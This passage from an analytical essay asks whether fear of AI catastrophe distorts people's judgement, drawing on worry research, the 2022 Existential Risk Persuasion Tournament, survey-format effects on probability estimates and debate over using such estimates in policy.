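In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman, psychologists at Pennsylvania State University, compared the worries of 29 people with what happened next. The participants had generalised anxiety disorder, a condition in which people worry excessively about many things and find it hard to stop. For ten days they wrote down their worries whenever prompted and reviewed them online each night. They tracked the outcomes until day 30.

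Of the outcomes they had feared, 91.4% did not happen. The most common result was that none of a person's worries came true.

That figure alone doesn't show that the participants misjudged anything. A person who gives each of a hundred worries a 10% chance should expect about ninety of them not to come true. The participants were mistaken because, on average, they had expected far more of their worries to come true than did. LaFreniere and Newman had no comparison group of calmer people, and some participants may have prevented what they feared by acting on their worries.

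In Sloat's *Researchers Prove That What You're Worried About Isn't Likely to Come True*, LaFreniere says he was amazed by the gap between people's gut feeling about how likely a worry was to come true and their rational estimate, which he had asked for separately. Some people's gut feeling was 85%, while their rational estimate was zero. A survey that asks AI researchers for the probability of catastrophe may get only the rational estimate. A researcher might answer 5% but have a gut feeling of 60%, and that feeling could affect how he sleeps or whether he lets his child out, even if the survey never recorded it.

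*'Flashforward' mental imagery in adolescents* (Lau-Zhu, Stacey and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that people can feel strongly about an imagined event without thinking it likely. In the study, 87 British adolescents aged 10 to 16 answered questions about images of the future that came to mind involuntarily. Participants who found their images more emotional had more symptoms of anxiety, but those who thought the imagined events more likely did not. More than half of the images were pleasant, so this is only indirect evidence about fear.

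Keeping the diary seemed to help LaFreniere and Newman's participants, and those with the highest share of false alarms improved the most. Skenazy's advice to parents, to write down the fear and then let the child go, relies on the same kind of correction. This correction won't work for a fear of extinction. If the researcher writes "AI will kill everyone" in a diary and survives the month, he has learned almost nothing, because hardly anybody expected it to happen that month. A diary could still correct his smaller fears, such as the fear that a particular new model will cause a serious accident within a year of its release.

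### Jobs that rehearse disaster

Emergency doctors learn to rule out the worst first. A patient with chest pain may well have only indigestion, but the doctor checks for a heart attack first because the initial test takes minutes and missing a heart attack can be fatal. She isn't predicting a heart attack. If she took her own son to hospital every time he had a headache, she would be applying the same rule where the tests weren't worth the time and trouble.

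It is hard to find out whether a habit of worst-case thinking learned at work affects people's judgement elsewhere. If police officers thought burglary more likely than their neighbours did, the reason might be that cautious people choose to join the police. Officers also see a lot of burglaries, so their estimates might be more accurate. A convincing study would test recruits before training and again some years later, along with similar people who took other jobs, and ask both groups about dangers they didn't deal with at work.

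Lisa Perez and colleagues came closer to measuring life outside work in a small survey, published in 2010, of American investigators who had to look at images of child abuse. Those with more symptoms of work-related distress also reported being more protective of their families and more distrustful in general. But they answered only once, so nobody knows how protective they were before they took the job. They might also have been right to be more careful after seeing what some adults do to children.

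A study of medical students provides weak evidence in the other direction. An old belief holds that students who read about diseases all day begin to think they have them. Oliver Howes and Paul Salkovskis tested this in the 1990s and found medical students no more anxious about their health than other students. Selection could explain this result too, because people who are terrified of illness may avoid medicine. The study also measured anxiety about health, which is close to what the students study, rather than their judgement of unrelated dangers.

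### When imagining failure helps

Some people do better when they expect to do badly. In the 1980s the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described a strategy they called *defensive pessimism*. A student using it expects to fail the next exam despite having always passed, thinks through everything that could go wrong, and prepares for it. Norem and Cantor told some of these pessimists that, judging by their past results, they would do well on a set of puzzles. Those pessimists did worse than the ones who got no such encouragement.

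Norem and Stacie Spencer later had people throw darts after a guided exercise. Defensive pessimists threw best after imagining mistakes and how they would correct them, whereas optimists threw best after imagining something relaxing. This may help explain why premortems did so little for people's efforts when Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested them. They gave the exercise to everybody, but it may suit only defensive pessimists.

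Defensive pessimism improves performance without improving judgement. People who use it tend to do about as well as optimists but predict that they will do worse, so their forecasts are useful but wrong. That is fine for a student who only needs the forecast to motivate her to revise, but an AI researcher who gives a government an estimate of extinction risk needs it to be accurate as well.

In a treatment called worry exposure, therapists also ask patients to imagine the worst outcome of a worry in detail and stay with that picture until the fear subsides. Jürgen Hoyer and colleagues tested it in 2009 on people with generalised anxiety disorder. It reduced their anxiety about as much as relaxation training did, and more than being on a waiting list did.

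Worriers often imagine bad outcomes without getting this benefit. One explanation is that they move on to the next "what if" before the fear has had time to fade. Petrini and Arendt-Nielsen describe this as a way of avoiding the threat while seeming to think about it. Worriers also tend to think in words more than pictures, which may make matters worse. In *Verbal worry facilitates attention to threat in high-worriers*, people who worried a great deal spent three two-minute periods thinking about a current worry, in either words or pictures. Worrying in words made them quicker to attend to threats.

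Treatment can lower estimates of danger as well as fear. White and colleagues questioned 36 of their traumatised patients again after cognitive therapy, which helps people test frightening beliefs. The form used for trauma usually includes going back over the event in imagination. The patients' estimates of how likely further traumas were had fallen to about the same level as healthy people's, but the study had no untreated patients for comparison, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

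This seems to conflict with Szpunar and Schacter's finding that students found bad events more plausible after imagining them four times. But the students pictured each scene only briefly, and nobody challenged what they imagined. The patients went over a single event at length, with a therapist who helped them look for evidence that it was unlikely to happen again. The evidence may have lowered their estimates of the risk, while the long exposure lowered their fear.

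A researcher writing about an AI takeover may spend weeks on one scenario, as a therapy patient might, and could well become calmer about it. But his estimate of the risk wouldn't improve unless he also looked for reasons the scenario might not happen. He also has no therapist to tell him that his fear is out of proportion, and nobody can be sure that it is.

### Pensions, degrees and children

Several people who expect an AI catastrophe have changed how they live. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026), which reports on his interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. In August 2025 *Forbes* reported that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was afraid AI might kill everyone before she could graduate. She went to work for an AI safety organisation.

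The most detailed account is a Business Insider feature by Rob Price. A later Chinese version appears in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026). Price interviewed an AI safety researcher, under the pseudonym Henry, who thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within a few years. Henry had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work, was giving a third of his income to AI safety charities, and was planning a shelter against engineered diseases, made from a pressurised tent and air filters. Others in the feature were spending their retirement savings or freezing their eggs, and one campaigner had divorced over a disagreement about AI risk.

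These choices look strange, but some of them follow from the beliefs. Suppose that £1 saved today will buy £2 worth of goods at retirement. This is what the saver can expect to get for it:

| Chance that there will be no retirement | Expected value of £1 saved |
|---|---|
| 10% | £1.80 |
| 50% | £1.00 |
| 60% | £0.80 |

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) discusses whether someone facing a 10% risk should invest in a pension. By this calculation, they clearly should. Someone who put the risk above 50% could reasonably spend the money now. The calculation leaves out how miserable it is to be old and poor, though, which is a good reason to save something anyway. Someone who believed the risk was 10% and stopped saving would be making a bad decision even if the estimate were right. If Soares is wrong, his mistake is in his beliefs about AI rather than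 in how he acts on them.

Henry's shelter passes a similar test. He expected it to cost less than $10,000, including food for three years. If his life is worth $10 million, the value Weitzman used, the shelter is worth buying if it improves his chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks engineered diseases are a serious threat could easily believe it would. We can't use this kind of calculation to judge whether he was right to give up dating.

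People who expect AI to go well change their lives too. The Chinese blogger who shared Price's feature had heard that young AI researchers in Silicon Valley were taking up smoking because they thought AI would cure cancer within a few years. If the story is true, smoking could harm them more than not saving harms Soares, since he can start saving again.

Most people who say they expect disaster seem to carry on as before. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. If half the country had stopped saving for retirement, the drop would have been obvious. "Somewhat likely" may mean 5% to one person and 50% to another, and people may choose it without believing it the way Soares does. Many may also see nothing useful they could change.

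Reporters look for people who have done something striking, and they don't interview a comparison group. A study of whether expecting an AI catastrophe distorts everyday judgement would have to look at decisions to which the forecast is irrelevant, such as whether to fly. It would also need to compare people who expect a catastrophe with equally anxious people who have no particular views about AI. Otherwise, any distortion it found might be due to general anxiety.

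## Are people who expect catastrophe worse forecasters, and how firm are their numbers?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who expect an AI catastrophe misjudge everyday risks such as flying or walking to school. But in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, people estimated how likely humanity was to die out by 2100 and also forecast events within the next three years. We can therefore compare their estimates of extinction risk with the accuracy of their short-term forecasts.

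### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and Philip Tetlock was one of its organisers. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, mostly on events no more than two years ahead. The tournament had 172 questions, on subjects ranging from the price of hydrogen to human extinction.

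*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for explanations that improved other people's forecasts as well as for accuracy. Nobody could wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the report it introduced:

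| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are a record of what people thought in 2022.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Fear of one danger spreading to others could explain this, but so could general gloominess or a preference for larger numbers. Some participants may also have had a good reason to link the dangers, such as the fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus.

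Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially moved the other side. The audience at Harvard had raised its estimate by six points in an hour, but many of the specialists had held their opinions for years. The format may also have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for anonymous teammates to reply, and having forgotten the subject by the time they did.

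### How the gloomiest participants scored

By the middle of 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The participants who gave the highest risks of catastrophe did no better or worse on these than anyone else. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This suggests that a habit of expecting the worst doesn't harm people's judgement of other things, but it doesn't support these participants' estimates of extinction.

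The scoring could detect large differences in skill. The institute also put the questions to educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the third percentile of the participants. If expecting catastrophe had made people that much worse at forecasting, the difference would probably have been obvious.

A smaller handicap could easily have gone unnoticed. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change. Someone with poor judgement could have scored well by assuming that everything would stay the same. With so few questions, luck also affects the scores and hides weak correlations.

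The participants were also unusual. About 42% of the specialists had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. A researcher preoccupied by fear of AI would probably not have finished a four-month tournament with questions on nuclear weapons and carbon capture.

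A correlation also can't show how years of imagining disasters affected anyone's forecasting. The gloomiest participants may have begun as better forecasters than the rest and lost their advantage. The questions were also about public affairs, so a participant could have answered them all well and still been unreasonably afraid of flying. The tournament is evidence against the claim that people who expect catastrophe are bad forecasters in general, but it doesn't show how well they judge risks in daily life.

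### What forecasters missed about AI

The largest errors on AI went in the opposite direction from the one that critics of worst-case thinking would predict. Participants had given probabilities for how well AI would do on three standard tests, and for when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

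| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a good forecaster will sometimes give a 10% chance to something that happens. If the four events in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, but they weren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed all four, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four.

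On climate technology, however, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, which would explain why they did better on AI, where progress was fast.

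Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

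Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in the summer of 2026, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He says the methods that work in every other field seem to fail for AI, though some experts he spoke to don't think there is a problem.

*AI 2027* offers another test. The scenario, published in 2025, describes AI's progress almost month by month, and in one of its two endings AI kills everyone. If imagining a catastrophe vividly ruined people's judgement of timing, its forecasts should have been far too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. The forecasts were too early but closer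 than most forecasters', and the revenue forecast was too low. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and forecasting AI well doesn't show whether someone judges other dangers well.

Fast progress should raise some people's estimates of catastrophe more than others'. Suppose that in 2022 somebody gave a 20% chance that AI more capable than people would arrive this century, and a 2% chance that it would then kill everyone. Their estimate of the overall risk would be 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If they now feel certain that such AI is coming, their estimate rises to 2%. It can't go higher unless they also change the 2% figure, and a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence about what an AI would do with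 its abilities. Somebody who was already certain in 2022 that such AI was coming should change only the date, although an earlier date leaves less time to make AI safe.

Forecasts by AI models seem to follow similar reasoning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave a 0.47% chance that, by the end of 2030, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. When each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had forecast, its estimate rose by a factor of about 1.4, which would take 0.47% to roughly 0.7%.

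### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates about extinction. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the number X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

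The first estimate, 5% or 1 in 20, was 750,000 times the second. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss falls from 400 million lives to about 530. This difference is far larger than any disagreement between specialists and superforecasters, and the respondents had learned nothing new about the danger.

The follow-up changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples. A proper test would need all four combinations:

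| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The format could matter because people who answer in percentages tend to think of whole numbers from 1 to 99. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million would have had to write 0.0001%, and many people would write 1% instead. The examples could matter because they suggested how big X might be. The median answer was slightly less likely than a baby becoming president, so people may have found the rarest example on the list and chosen odds just beyond it. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the format or the examples were responsible, and one offered to bet that it was mainly the examples.

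*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". This is compatible with the survey result because those people were reading a number, while the graduates were choosing one. If "1 in 1,000" sounds worse than "0.1%", someone who wants to say that extinction is very unlikely will need a larger X. So the "1 in X" format probably lowered the estimates, although it is hard to believe that a difference in tone could account for a factor of 750,000. The same paper advises against asking people to compare "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which the list of examples required.

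Neither answer can be called the public's real belief. Most people have probably never had a reason to choose between 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million, and they took their number from the question.

Specialists and superforecasters also answered in percentages, and the institute did not repeat the experiment on them. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for people with settled views or practice in using probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If it were a thousand times weaker than it was for the public, it would still be a factor of 750, which would turn the specialists' 3% for AI into about 1 in 25,000. After the tournament, developing better methods for eliciting low probabilities became one of the institute's five research priorities, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.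 When the institute scored the 38 questions in 2025, it still listed this work as forthcoming.

### What the estimates of 2026 refer to

Several well-known researchers warned the public about AI in the same week of September 2026. They predicted different things, though newspapers tended to treat their warnings as one. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, CBS News reported. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano gave no number there and did not mention extinction, and people could survive a permanent loss of control.

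*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey about a much milder outcome. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, or cost more than $100 billion, as Hurricane Katrina did. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

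| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| The institute's expert panel | AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030; by 2050; by 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Four AI models | The same | By 2030; by 2050; by 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
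| 272 experts | Dangerous capabilities lead to a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm | By late 2030 | 21.5% |

The 272 experts' figure is about 70 times the panel's figure for 2030, yet the two groups might agree about AI. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage without killing anyone would count towards the experts' figure but not the panel's. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have focused on financial losses because they are easy to count. They present the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not a measure of how often such harm happens. The figures are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the categories overlap, and when Tetlock had experts judge many scenarios one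 by one, their probabilities added up to far more than 1.

Reports of these estimates quickly lose such details. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) summarised the result as a 20% chance of something catastrophic that harms humanity or kills a million people, leaving out the $100 billion. Its headline misreported the 20% probability as one in five scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of extinction, whereas Axios calls it a chance of a "catastrophic outcome". A column in The Irish Times used a 10% risk of extinction by 2030. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade would come to only about 4% by then if the risk were steady.

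Some surveys don't collect estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view whether their estimate was 1% or 50%.

### Can governments use these numbers?

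Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and no theory of it. Astronomers, by contrast, can work out the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record could show who is good at judging very small risks.

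Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating the risk of rare events. The Brier score, a common rule, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a one in a million chance, a forecaster who says 1% will almost always get a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gives the true figure will get practically none. On an ordinary question where the event happens, a forecast of 60% gets a penalty of 0.16 and a forecast of 70% gets 0.09. That difference of 0.07 equals the total penalty for saying 1% on 700 of the rare questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to separate a perfect forecaster from one who is identical but never goes below 1%.

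The calculation assumes that the questions cover events of every likelihood. A tester who asked only about rare events would need far fewer questions. If somebody gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, we could reasonably suspect exaggeration, because if the forecasts were correct, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. We still wouldn't know whether skill at judging rare floods or coups carries over to AI.

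Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The specialists' links to effective altruism fit this suspicion, and so does the tournament's finding that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

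Later results have weakened part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They wrote that anyone who did use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters', since trained forecasters usually beat specialists. In the 2025 scoring, the two groups did equally well overall, and the specialists were closer on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is good evidence for judging a forecaster, and by that standard the people who expected slow progress have lost credibility.

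A few months before the tournament began, its organisers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes so slowly. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that forecasters have proved useful for probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%. Most of the tournament's estimates of extinction by AI were below 5%. A yes-or-no question can also hide how bad an outcome would be. A forecast of "more than a million deaths" would be equally right if a million and one people died or if everyone did. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) makes a similar objection.

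*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Molly Hickman, 2024) defends explicit probabilities on the grounds that they make it possible to check who has been right, and that governments can use them alongside scenarios. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and co-wrote the paper on the tournament, so she has a stake in the method. Verbal estimates are no more reliable than numerical ones. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Tetlock points out that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, which lets experts avoid ever being proved wrong.

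There is good evidence that forecasts on ordinary questions are reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, in a study of about a million forecasts on four platforms, the predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. The longest forecasts covered years rather than the rest of the century.

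It is also hard to make policy without implying some probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader wanted policies that would also help if it were high.

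A rough estimate can still be good enough for a particular decision. In the earlier example of slowing down AI, the break-even risk was 0.125% if the slowdown removed the whole risk of extinction, and 1.25% if it removed only a tenth. The specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both justify the first slowdown, but only the specialists' estimate would justify the second. The public's estimate depended on how the survey asked the question, and was either 2%, which would justify both slowdowns, or 1 in 30 million, which would justify neither.
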